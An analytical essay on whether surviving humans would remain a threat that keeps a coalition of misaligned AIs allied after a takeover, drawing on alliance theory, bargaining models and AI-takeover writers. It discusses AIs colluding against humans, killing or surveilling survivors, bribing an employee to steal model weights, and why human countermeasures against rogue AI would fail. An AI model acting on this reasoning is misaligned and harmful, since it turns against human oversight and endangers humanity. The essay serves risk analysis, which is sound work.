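# Would a defeated humanity remain a threat that holds an AI coalition together?

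## The question and the ideas it rests on

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their makers did not intend, seize effectively all power from humans, who may or may not survive. Either a single system or an AI coalition could do this. An AI coalition is two or more systems with different goals that act together against humanity. Whether the coalition holds together after it wins depends partly on whether the defeated humans remain dangerous enough to give its members a reason to keep cooperating.

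Suppose two rival companies have each built an AI system, A and B, and the two systems have jointly taken control of the world's armies, power grids and factories. A and B want to use the planet's energy and materials for different ends, and neither can use what the other has taken. Each must decide whether to keep cooperating or move against its partner. Humans no longer govern anything, but some are still alive, know how the power stations work, and want to regain control. The residual threat is the harm these humans could still do to A and B, alone or with help.

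Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that advanced AI systems such as A and B might ally because they could bargain with each other faster and more precisely than with people, inspect each other's code, and agree to hand everything in the end to a jointly designed successor. One reader replied that a coalition of misaligned AIs would resemble the Axis powers of the Second World War, which he thought would almost certainly have come into conflict with each other if they had won.

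### Why alliances are expected to end with the danger

Scholars of international politics have long made the same guess. The political scientist Arnold Wolfers wrote in the encyclopedia entry *Alliances* (1968) that alliances usually "break up when the original common danger lessens or disappears", and often sooner. William Riker, in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), looked at the diplomacy that followed the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars and concluded that "the winning coalitions of total war do not long survive victory". He reasoned that a coalition wins things from a loser. Once the loser is gone, the coalition contains everyone, so a member who wants more can get it only from another member. Stephen Walt, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), also thought victorious coalitions "likely to disintegrate with the conclusion of peace".

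In *Victims of Success?*, a study of alliances after victory, James Davis finds two strands in this reasoning. The victors quarrel over the spoils because each fears that the other will get the larger share and later use it against them. And with the enemy gone, each sees the other as the only remaining power that could harm it. Davis doubts the rule. He checked it against the great-power coalitions from 1814 to 1945 and found that, of the cases scholars usually cite, only the break-up of the Second World War alliance fits, and that one imperfectly. Where other allies fell out, he blames political and ideological differences, above all over what kind of order should follow the war. A and B disagree about that too, so his doubts give little reason to expect their coalition to last. Victors do not always fight each other, however. Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the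 Shadow of Shifting Power*, found that at least two members later fought each other in twelve of the twenty-six winning coalitions since 1815.

Davis also records a case of the opposite view, that a defeated enemy is useful to an alliance as long as it remains a threat. After Napoleon's defeat, Tsar Alexander opposed dismembering France, partly because he thought a lingering French threat would discourage Prussia and Austria from acting independently in central Europe.

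Walt (1997), in *Why alliances endure or collapse*, writes that an alliance can loosen when its enemy weakens, when one member grows much stronger than the rest, or when members become able to meet the danger alone. A successful takeover could cause all three changes at once. Walt also expects offensive alliances, which form to attack a particular target, to be more fragile than defensive ones. His examples include the Balkan League, whose members fought each other within days of beating Turkey in 1913. An AI coalition against humanity would be offensive in this sense, though its members might see it as a defence against human attempts to shut them down.

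Some alliances outlive their purpose. *American Alliances and the Long Peace* puts the life of the average alliance at about eleven years and contrasts this with NATO, which still existed thirty years after the Cold War. Walt attributes such survival to a dominant leader that pays or coerces the others, shared institutions, or a sense of common identity. A and B could build joint institutions, but Walt observes that even the strongest advocates of institutions expect them to help mainly when the members' aims are compatible, and A and B have incompatible aims by assumption.

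### Four components of threat

In *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), Walt argues that states ally against whoever threatens them most, even if someone else is stronger. If the same is true of AIs, defeated humans could still matter to a coalition, though they would hardly matter if strength alone decided alliances. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union allied against Germany because of what it was doing, even though together they outspent it on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. Walt's balance-of-threat theory breaks threat into four components: aggregate power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. He wrote about states, but A could use the same components to assess the threats from humans and from B.

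Aggregate power is the total people, industry and technology that a rival can draw on. B has far more of it than the humans do. B may hold half the world's industry, while the humans hold only what the victors overlooked or chose not to take.

Proximity matters because a nearby rival can do harm more easily than a distant one. People live next to the substations, cables and cooling plants that keep A running, and if A still depends on human technicians, they work inside its facilities. A no longer needs those technicians once it is self-sufficient, meaning it has enough robots, power and industry to keep running and multiplying with no humans alive. B is close to A in another way. It may share networks and even data centres with A, and physical distance matters little between systems that can attack each other over a network.

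B would have more offensive capability than humans. Humans might cut power lines or fire a weapon the AIs had failed to seize, but B could do the same on a far larger scale and could also attack A's software.

The strongest reason for A to watch the humans is what it thinks they intend. It can expect nearly all of them to want to undo the takeover, whereas B has kept its bargains so far. But A also knows that B wants the same matter and energy as A, for a different purpose, and it has seen B turn on its own builders.

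B therefore looks like the greater danger in power and offensive capability. Humans may be the more hostile party, and their proximity depends on how far the AIs still need human labour. Walt gives no formula for combining these components and concedes that a balance of threats would be difficult to measure. Overall, B seems the greater threat, but the comparison is not conclusive, and humans cannot be dismissed as a threat merely because they are weak.

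### Degrees of defeat, and the ways to stay dangerous

Much depends on how badly humanity has lost. In the mildest case, people are disempowered but free. They keep their towns, their farms and much of their equipment, but have no say in anything the AIs care about. In a harsher case, the AIs confine people to guarded settlements and provide what they live on. A war or an epidemic might leave only scattered survivors, without industry and mostly in hiding. If everyone is dead, humans can neither fight nor take sides, so the question of a residual threat doesn't arise and A and B have only each other to consider.

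The victors partly choose which of these conditions comes about, which is a problem for the idea of a lasting human threat. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a state may prefer to fight when the cost of deterring an enemy forever exceeds the expected cost of trying to eliminate the threat. A and B face the same comparison. The more trouble the humans cause, the stronger the case for killing them, but killing them would also remove whatever they contributed to holding the coalition together. The coalition might spare them if the AIs are not yet self-sufficient and need people to run the machines, or because A may want to keep some humans in reserve for use against B.

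Living humans could remain dangerous through open resistance, such as sabotage or guerrilla war, or through hidden capabilities, such as a weapon the victors never found or a concealed flaw in the AIs' software. A danger the victors don't know about cannot influence their decisions, but the suspicion that something remains might hold the coalition together, even if that suspicion is wrong.

The remaining possibility is recruitment, in which one victor allies with all or part of the defeated side against another victor. Humans who could achieve nothing alone might decide an even contest between A and B. Recruitment would ordinarily split the coalition, but fear of it could conceivably hold the coalition together if A and B agreed to guard the humans jointly so that neither could make a separate deal with them.

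### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says defeated humans "would still be a threat" may mean that humans could still do harm, that they would be more dangerous to each AI than the other AI is, or that containing them would take more than one AI. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

Humans' ability to do harm does not by itself give A a reason to keep B as an ally. For example, resistance groups might destroy one per cent of A's power lines every year. A would want to stop the raids, but it could repair the lines and hunt the saboteurs without B's help. If A stood to gain from attacking B before the raids began, it probably still would.

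Suppose next that humans are more dangerous to A than B is, but A can hold them down without help. The alliance may lapse in this case too. The National Interest's *How Do Alliances End?* describes a common threat that retreats until countering it "no longer demands concerted action", and Walt's point about allies who acquire their own means of defence supports the same conclusion. A might keep the peace with B for a while to avoid fighting on two fronts, but this would only be a truce, which could end as soon as A had the humans under control.

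Or perhaps containing humanity does take both AIs, but B is still the greater danger to A. Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, model enemies who ally against a common threat and must weigh distrust of the ally against the danger outside. A would constantly face that tradeoff. It could also suspect B of leaving containment to A while B spent its own resources on growth. Wolford, Landry and Galambos (2026), in *Collective Deterrence*, treat such free riding as one way joint deterrence can fail.

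A containment coalition is a group of victors who stay allied after a war to keep the defeated side from recovering. For it to last, the defeated side must still be able to resist, but each member must also need its partner's help and expect to lose more from a human recovery than it could gain by betraying that partner.

### Power shifts and the commitment problem

Even if humans remained a serious threat, A and B would still have to cope with each other's growth. Two systems that copy themselves, redesign their successors and build factories would probably not grow at exactly the same rate. The resulting change in the allies' relative strength over time is called a power shift. Power shifts create a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party that will later be stronger cannot bind itself to keep it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence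 at a Glance, describes a rising state that would like to promise restraint and a declining state that would like to accept. Both know the promise will be worthless once power has shifted, so the declining state may attack while it still can.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) formalized the argument. In its model, one side makes a demand in each period, the other accepts it or fights, and the winner of a war sets the terms permanently. As an invented example, suppose the whole prize is worth 1 unit a year and each AI values next year's payoff at nine tenths of this year's, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 10 units. B has a 50% chance of beating A this year but only a 20% chance from next year on, and a war reduces B's payoff by 1 unit.

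If B attacks now, it can expect half of 10 less the cost of the war, which is 4. If it waits, the most that A can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year A need leave B only what B could get by fighting from weakness: a fifth of 10, less 1, which comes to 1, or 0.9 in today's terms. Waiting is worth 1.9 at best, and B attacks. Yet a permanent equal split would have been worth 5 to each of them, with no war to pay for. They miss it because nobody can enforce it. In general, B attacks when

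δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight on next year's payoff, and c is B's cost of war. With the numbers above, the left side is 0.22 and the right side 0.01.

As Fearon stresses, the declining side, here B, fears the peace it will have to accept later. It need not expect A to attack. Fearon assumes that both sides know each other's strength and motives perfectly, so neither has made a mistake. AIs that could read each other's code might therefore clear up every misunderstanding and still face the same problem.

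The spoils of a takeover would tend to make matters worse, because data centres and factories are themselves sources of strength. Fearon shows that bargaining over such things creates its own commitment problem, since a side that gives some up today will be weaker tomorrow. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to Stalin in 1939 largely for this reason. Powell traces all these cases to large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power. A slow or small shift is less dangerous, and Fearon notes that a rising side may have reason to hand over some of its new strength to avoid an attack. For example, A could give B some factories.

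A more radical solution would be for A and B to build Ruthenis's joint successor. If they could do so and verify that it would serve both their goals, they would have solved the commitment problem and would need no human threat to hold them together. Ruthenis concedes that each AI might try to sabotage the successor during its construction, though he expects them to overcome this problem.

Where no such device exists, a residual threat could still help by making a fight between A and B riskier, because the humans might recover while the two fought. Phillips and Wolford find in their model that a powerful defeated side can make the victors' promises to each other credible where they would otherwise have gone to war. Whether humans would be powerful in the model's sense after a takeover is a separate question.

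### Why the evidence is indirect

No AI coalition has ever defeated humanity, so the available evidence is indirect. It consists of arguments about how AIs would behave, assessments of what humans could still do, formal models, the record of human coalitions, and experiments with people and with present-day AI agents. The historical record is the richest of these, but it fits the case poorly in at least two respects. First, Davis remarks that defeated states usually return to the international system within years, which gives the victors a recovering enemy to worry about. Defeated humans might never recover, or might be killed, so a lasting human threat is less likely than history would suggest. Second, AIs might be able to read each other's intentions from their code, or merge into a single agent that wants what both of them wanted, which no two states have ever been able to do. Merging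 might keep the AIs together even without a human threat.

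## What writers on AI takeover have argued

Writers on AI takeover have mostly tried to explain how AI systems might win. Few discuss what the winners do next, so most of their arguments need some extension to cover A and B after a victory.

### Why AIs might deal with each other rather than with humans

Ruthenis's *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against a proposal to control dangerous AIs by having misaligned systems supervise one another. The proposal's reasoning is that these systems presumably care no more for each other than for people, so humans could reward them for informing on each other. Ruthenis agrees that they would feel no mutual loyalty but expects them to conspire anyway, as oligarchs who fear and hate one another still exploit a country together. Ruthenis argues that powerful parties can talk to each other more often, and with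 less explanation, than they can talk to the weak. Each exchange is a chance to defend one's interests, so whoever misses most of them does badly in the final deal.

His example is a pre-industrial tribe that meets colonisers from two industrial nations. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, and the tribe knows the territory, so one of its members tries to play them off against each other. He leaks to each nation some of what the other has revealed, then picks one as a partner and offers to lead the other into a trap in exchange for protection. The partner takes the offer seriously. But it meets its enemy many times before it next meets the tribe, and at one of those meetings it hints, to score a point, that the tribe isn't fond of the enemy. The enemy grows suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work. After more hints, both nations know about the scheme,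 the enemy makes a counter-offer that the tribe can't match, and the two nations cheat the tribe together.

After a takeover, surviving humans would be in the tribe's position. If they offered A their help against B, A might find the offer useful mainly as something to trade with B. A would then be less likely to recruit them, which is one of the ways humans could remain dangerous.

One commenter replied that colonial history went differently, with colonisers racing and fighting each other for territory and cooperating very little, while native peoples picked one side or another. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised had ended up better off, especially by trying to play both sides. The commenter conceded that they generally hadn't, but thought that their choice of ally had mattered, since the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. The two positions are compatible,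 because rival empires can fight each other for a century and still take all of the native peoples' land. But the commenter's point matters more for the stability of a coalition, because if colonisers fought over the spoils while native peoples were still resisting, a weak common enemy was not enough to keep them at peace.

Fast negotiation also does little for the commitment problem, which in Fearon's model arises even between fully informed rivals.

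Ruthenis has another argument that does cover how the AIs would divide the spoils, though he thinks his main case doesn't need it. It relies on logical decision theories, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons in the same way. Ruthenis expects very capable AIs to converge on the same methods of reasoning, because some methods are better than others. Each AI could then predict the others from its own reasoning, so they could agree without communicating to overthrow humanity and share the spoils honestly. A secret plan to cheat would fail, because every other AI would have thought of it too.

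This argument depends on the AIs reasoning very similarly. The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, suggests that AIs with widely different architectures might struggle to coordinate, and recommends such variety as a safety measure. The argument is also most convincing when the AIs are in similar positions. Once A is growing faster than B, the same reasoning could lead B to attack and A to wait. Ruthenis might answer that they would have settled on a policy of honesty before either knew which would grow faster. That is possible, but B would have to stick to the policy after learning that it is growing more slowly.

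### Mortal enemies, or no bloc at all

A much bleaker view of AI alliances assumes that each system wants to maximise a single thing. If A wants to turn all available matter into one product and B wants to turn it into another, A permanently loses whatever matter B uses. On this view, the two are mortal enemies from the start, and so are successive versions of the same system if the developers changed its goal in between. They might still cooperate for a time, because humans who discovered one system's plot would probably act against all of them, but each would expect to fight the others in the end.

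Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AIs, A and B, have a 90% chance of beating humanity together and a 50% chance alone. If they fight each other, whichever attacks first wins 70% of the time, and if neither attacks first the odds are even. If A waits until the humans have lost, its chance of ending up with everything is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. If it attacks B beforehand, it must also beat humanity alone, and its chance is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. A therefore waits, and B does the same. Once the humans have lost, A has a 70% chance if it attacks first and at best 50% if it doesn't. The danger from humans made waiting the better choice, and their defeat removes that danger.

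The alliance might not last even that long. A slow-growing AI has reason to attack a faster one early, and the only party strong enough to punish a traitor would be another AI that might benefit from ruining both sides. If one AI came close to total victory on its own, stopping it would become the other's most urgent task, and the other might help the humans do it.

Incompatible goals don't make war inevitable, however, because fighting destroys some of what both sides want. If a war between A and B would wreck a fifth of the planet's useful resources, an even chance of winning is worth 0.4 of the total to each, while a peaceful half is worth 0.5, so both should prefer to divide the resources. But if attacking first raises the chance of winning to 0.7, it is worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, and no division can give both of them that much. Predicting a fight to the death therefore requires assuming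 something besides clashing goals, such as an advantage to the attacker or a coming shift in power. If A and B merged their goals into those of a single agent, the question of what holds them together would no longer arise.

Other writers doubt that AIs would form a bloc against humans. They argue that AIs will have different owners, jobs and goals, and that being made of software gives them no common cause. An AI that expects newer models to overtake it has much the same interest as a human pensioner in a legal system that protects the property of the weak. If AIs can get rich by lawful trade, robbing people who are no danger to them would gain them little and would weaken rules they rely on themselves. A commenter on Ruthenis's post expects the AIs to split instead, with those partly aligned with human interests gathering around humanity and the misaligned ones forming a counter-coalition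 out of necessity.

The usual reply is that respect for law won't protect people for long once they have nothing to trade and their cities are worth more as raw material. AIs that generally obey the law could still agree among themselves to change it.

If no anti-human bloc exists, there may never be a victorious AI coalition. If one did form, its members would have lied to humans and broken the law to gain power, which would make their promises to each other less believable. They would also have overthrown the courts and governments that might have enforced those promises. Revolutionaries often turn on each other for similar reasons. The AIs might try to solve this problem by agreeing in advance that each will hold some bargaining power after the takeover. For example, one might control the power stations and another the chip factories. This would work without any human threat, but only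 until one of them could build what the other held.

### Reasons to kill the survivors

Humans could remain a threat after an AI takeover only if some survived. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now living, on average, and that there is about a 25% chance it would kill everyone. He calls the subject very speculative and the notes low-effort.

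He attributes most of the extinction risk to industrial growth, with a 15% chance that AIs would wipe out humanity as a side effect of it, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for materials. He adds 4% for AIs that actively want people dead. If industrial growth has not already killed everyone, he sees a 5% chance of extinction from the takeover itself, which includes killing people to make victory more certain or to keep power afterwards.

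He expects survivors mainly because keeping people alive, perhaps in shelters on a wrecked planet, would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very faint preference for human survival could be enough to make the AIs do this, as could a trade with some other powerful being that cared about humans.

But Greenblatt makes an exception for AIs that are racing each other to build industry and cannot coordinate. An AI that slowed down to protect people might lose a substantial share of resources to its rivals. If a coalition collapsed into such a race, the race could kill the humans whose continued resistance was supposed to hold the coalition together.

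He also describes two ways incomplete control could affect how many people survive. AIs without total dominance might be slightly threatened by humans and kill most of them to retain power. But killing fewer people might help the AIs keep human allies for some transitional period. An AI could act on both considerations by sparing its collaborators and killing everyone else. The survivors would then be the people least inclined to resist it, although a rival AI might still try to win them over.

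Nate Soares makes a stronger version of the security argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Humans who have just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could build another. They might be too weak to challenge the first system themselves, but the second could be strong enough. Soares thinks taking people apart for materials would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every such attempt, especially if they tried to evade the monitoring.

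A little kindness toward humans may not be enough to overcome this. Let *v* be the value A places on human survival, as a fraction of the value it places on everything else it wants, and let *q* be the chance that the survivors would ruin everything else. Ignoring the other drawbacks of sparing them, A gains by doing so only if *v* is greater than *q*. If A cares about people a thousandth as much as about its other aims, it has to be more than 99.9% sure that they are harmless. That would be hard to establish, because the survivors might have computer chips the AIs had missed, or might discover a flaw in the AIs' software that the AIs had overlooked. People escape even from prisons, where guards control nearly everything the inmates can touch. It is also unclear how humans could prove that they were not planning a counter-coup.

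Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that a strong AI could meet such a standard with very few resources. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion. Another commenter thought that several superintelligent guards for every person would need few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

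Weaker AIs would find it harder to monitor the people they had defeated. Suppose they could process 10¹⁶ tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, in their first six months. Spending all of them on watching 8 billion people would allow about five tokens per person per minute, which is very little for reading anyone's messages, let alone working out the intentions behind them. If they watched only the most dangerous tenth of humanity, they would have about fifty. Christiano accepts that weak AIs might kill a great many people during a takeover because they had no other way to be sure those people weren't a threat.

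This leaves little room for a containment coalition. If A is as strong as Christiano's advanced civilisation, it can guard the humans without B, and if it is weak enough to need help, it has more reason to kill them. For the same reason, Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction does not imply a 75% chance of a lasting human threat, because people are most likely to survive where they pose no threat. His figures also include takeovers by a single AI, where there is no coalition to hold together.

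If the demand for near-certainty is a reason to keep the coalition together, a further difficulty is that it also gives the AIs reason to fear each other. If AI A cannot tolerate a 0.1% risk from scattered humans, it should be even less comfortable with AI B, which has factories, weapons and a comparable intellect. A may still deal with the humans first because B can fight back more effectively. The two AIs would then have a reason to cooperate until the humans were dead, after which each would have only the other to fear.

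Christiano thinks that conflict among powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster would hardly matter to AIs as a whole, but it could decide a war between two of them, so each might seize whatever humans needed to live. Soares doubts that there would be long fights over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, before the remaining humans could make much difference. Neither expects those humans to keep the AIs from fighting each other.

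### Deals with the defeated

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell the most detailed story of humans taking the AIs' side, in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. In the story, society has confined artificial general intelligence (AGI) to special facilities but lets narrower AIs operate freely in public. One narrower AI, which runs a social media service, has developed a human-like wish to survive. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AGI company, who takes the money, partly out of fear, and hands over a copy of the company's AGI. This AGI upgrades the social media AI to its own level, and the two announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots.

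More than a few per cent of humanity, but less than half, accept the two systems as their government. They include employees of the company that built many of the robots. A world war between these people and everyone else kills a large part of humanity, and the AGIs' side wins. The survivors lead pleasant lives, and many fall in love with AIs whose job is to placate them. Meanwhile, the AGIs quietly build enough robots to run an economy without human labour. They then harvest all living things, including their former supporters, for fuel and building material.

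Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possible scenario, to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. They continue the story after the victory, which few others do in any detail. But they never give the two AGIs conflicting goals, and the AGIs act as one government throughout. The recruitment takes place before the victory and sets humans against other humans. Afterwards the AGIs prevent resistance by keeping people content, so there is no human threat to hold them together, and they have no quarrel that would make such a threat necessary. The humans survive for as long as the economy needs them. If the AGIs had quarrelled during those years, each would have had a population of former supporters to call on.

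It is unclear whether anybody would believe an AI that offered to work with humans. Before a takeover, humans have some advantages as partners. One misaligned AI could expose a whole conspiracy, and people could offer it money or legal protection in return. Courts would back those promises, and people have their own reasons to uphold the courts. After a takeover, humans would no longer have the courts or most of the money.

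Goldstein identifies three obstacles to credible bargains between humans and AIs, using the same bargaining theory of war as Fearon. One is disagreement about who would win, which can leave no division that both sides prefer to war. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, the AIs put their own chance of winning at 70%, and the humans put theirs at 60%. The AIs then expect 0.56 of the original total from fighting and the humans expect 0.48, which adds up to 1.04, more than there is to share. Goldstein thinks such disagreements would be common because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. Some people might also refuse to believe that they could lose.

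Shifts in power are another obstacle, since AI abilities may improve in sudden jumps. An AI that let humans have an off switch would also shift power, but against itself.

Goldstein's remaining obstacle concerns the limits enemies observe even in wartime. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that these limits depend on focal points, conspicuous lines such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas that each side expects the other to respect. They tend to work when both sides have similar things to lose, because each army can spare the other's cities in the hope of saving its own. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return.

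All of this is about AIs with roughly human-level power. Goldstein sets aside much stronger systems because strategic models are of little use for such an unequal conflict, which he compares to people stepping on ant-hills. He does not discuss the period after an AI victory, when the gap in power would be closer to that. The obstacles he describes are still relevant to recruitment, because a weak party can matter when two strong ones are evenly matched.

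Suppose one AI, A, promises the human survivors a continent if they sabotage the power supply of another AI, B. The survivors can give this help only once. After B has lost, A can take the continent back and they can't stop it. They could demand an off-switch for A, but then A would be giving its former enemies a weapon against itself in order to defeat B. A would also struggle to judge what their help was worth, since people in hiding have a strong incentive to exaggerate what they can do.

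Surrender has the same problem, because a defeated humanity might sincerely promise never to build another AI but could not bind its grandchildren. A would have to decide whether to guard people for generations or kill them now. A and B are better placed to bargain with each other, because both have data centres and factories and so can retaliate in kind, and they may be able to inspect each other's code. Goldstein's analysis therefore partly supports Ruthenis's expectation that AIs would rather deal with each other than with humans, though shifts in power could still break their agreement.

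However, recruitment may not require a credible promise. People who expect A and B to kill them together may accept a doubtful offer from either one because they have little to lose. A needs their help only until B is gone.

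## Assessments of what defeated humans could still do

Human survivors' offers of help and threats matter only as far as the survivors can carry them out. Hardly anyone has studied what survivors could do after an AI takeover. Researchers have studied how long AIs will need human workers, how a government might fight an AI that had escaped control, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Much of this work assumes that people still run their own countries, so it tends to set upper limits on what a defeated humanity could do.

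### How long AIs will need human workers

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in January 2026. Her test is whether AIs could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thought they might pass it within five years and more likely than not would within ten. AIs that are capable of maintaining power stations would still fail the test if people were doing the work. Cotra doubts that, in the AI industry, the gap between AIs being able to do such work and actually doing it would last more than a couple of years.

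AIs run on chips, which need electricity, cooling and a building. This equipment wears out, so somebody has to repair and eventually replace it. Making new chips requires very pure quartz from specialised mines, factories that turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and machines that etch the wafers. Robots could do the mining, installation and repairs, but robots break down too, and making them takes more mines and factories. As long as any essential step in this work depends on people, AIs that killed everyone would eventually stop running too.

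Workers would have more leverage at some steps than at others. A strike by power station crews might shut down data centres within days, but chips already installed would keep running through a strike at the chip factories. If, for illustration, a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, the AIs would still have about a third of them after five years. They could use that time to learn the factory work or force people back to it.

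Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects AI to depend on human workers for far longer. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years below 10%, gave a median of fifty years, and saw a 10 or 20% chance that it would never come. Six years earlier he had written about wheeled delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere, and they still haven't. He thinks a robot that could replace a human worker would need hands about as sensitive as ours and a body that ran for years without costly repairs. Even with a good prototype, he estimates that building the hundred million or more robots needed would take ten to twenty years. He also expects some tasks to be left for people. Machines may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would still have to be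 there to do the rest.

Cotra thinks today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, better AI would quickly make the existing hardware useful. She also doesn't rule out that very intelligent AIs could skip conventional robots and design tiny self-replicating machines based on biology.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that AIs may already have this know-how by the time of a takeover, because companies would profit from training them on it, and that otherwise they could work it out by trial and error. Lee's example is more worrying for an AI coalition than for a company, because a takeover by war or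 epidemic could kill the technicians whose knowledge the AIs lacked.

Robot production has grown quickly since Cotra made her forecast. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide counts of 19,100 and just over 22,000 from two research firms, while a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. On any of these counts, makers shipped more in six months than they had built in all of 2025. Lee said that a rapid takeoff in numbers, even of mediocre robots, would be a sign that he was wrong. But Denain and Rivière point out that most buyers still want humanoids for research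 or marketing, because the machines can't yet do much useful work. Sales figures also don't show how long a robot lasts, which is one of Lee's main worries.

Even good robots would take years to replace the human workforce. In the debate, Cotra guessed that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. The main limits are the time needed to build factories and the supply of precision gears for the joints. At 10 million a year, replacing 30 million workers one for one would take three years. Denain and Rivière assume that humans run the factories, and they leave out robots that build other robots, so victorious AIs might increase production faster, or more slowly if the takeover had wrecked the factories.

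In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a scale of independence from human labour. AIs reach adequacy in an industry when they can barely keep it going without people. They reach parity when removing the AIs would slow the industry more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would speed it up. She expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. After that, AIs would mainly need wide deployment and enough robots to reach the same levels in producing chips and power.

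A barely self-sufficient coalition would survive a general strike but lose most of its output. Rivalry between A and B could therefore protect workers for some time after both became self-sufficient, because an AI that killed its workers before reaching supremacy would fall behind its rival.

However, the need for workers probably wouldn't hold A and B together, because each could guard its own. A would care about B's workers only if it needed what they made, and then trade, not a human threat, would be keeping the peace. A also wouldn't need to be fully self-sufficient to control its workforce. Lee thinks AIs could run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra adds that once AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough.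 One AI could coerce a few hundred strikers even if it might not be able to coerce tens of millions.

### Emergency measures against a rogue AI

Strikes work slowly, and only while AIs need workers. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined three quicker and more drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). Each was something the United States might do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. He concluded that none of them was likely to be reliable.

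The most destructive option open to defeated humans is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, which could damage electronics and power grids below. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside, and nobody can find out how much would fail without setting off a real pulse. The strongest effects cover a fairly small area, so a worldwide attack would probably take hundreds of explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate. The pulse would also wreck the electricity and communications that people needed to keep fighting, so using it would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than the humans.

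A human defeat would weaken some of these objections. The AIs would own the grids, and no other governments would be left to retaliate. People who grew their own food might lose less from a long blackout than the AIs would, although prisoners who depended on AI-run water and food supplies might lose everything. But A and B would presumably seize the world's nuclear weapons early, and they seem unlikely to overlook hundreds. A single missed weapon might cause serious regional damage, but the AIs could survive that if they had spread their data centres widely.

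Vermeer's second measure is a global internet shutdown, to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. This is unlikely to work well because the internet has too many alternative routes, including more than a thousand exchange points where networks meet, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private links. A capable AI might also manage without some of the services people need to navigate the network. At best a shutdown would contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet. A shutdown would also require simultaneous control of many organisations in many countries, which no government has even now. Defeated humans would have no such control, though they could still cut individual cables, which one AI or the other would then repair.

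The remaining measure is specialised AI. Vermeer considers programs that would multiply and use up the computing power a rogue AI needs, and a hunter program that would find and delete the AI. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other measures, but highly speculative. A hunter under tight human control might be too constrained to win, while a freer one could itself escape control. Its makers could give it whole data centres, a large advantage over a rogue AI that had to scavenge for computing power. After a takeover, A and B would have the data centres and the human programs would have to scavenge.

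Specialised AI may still be the measure most likely to survive a human defeat, because people can hide software in a small space and release it without an army. Its effect on the coalition would depend on its target. A program that used up everyone's computing power would threaten both A and B, but B might welcome, or even supply, one that attacked only A.

Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one group of data centres, because they don't have global reach. After a takeover, people may have little else left. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, names five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to operate globally: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Saboteurs would therefore have many targets. But Gruetzemacher thinks that just some of the five could keep an AI running in one region, so stopping it permanently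 would require damage almost everywhere.

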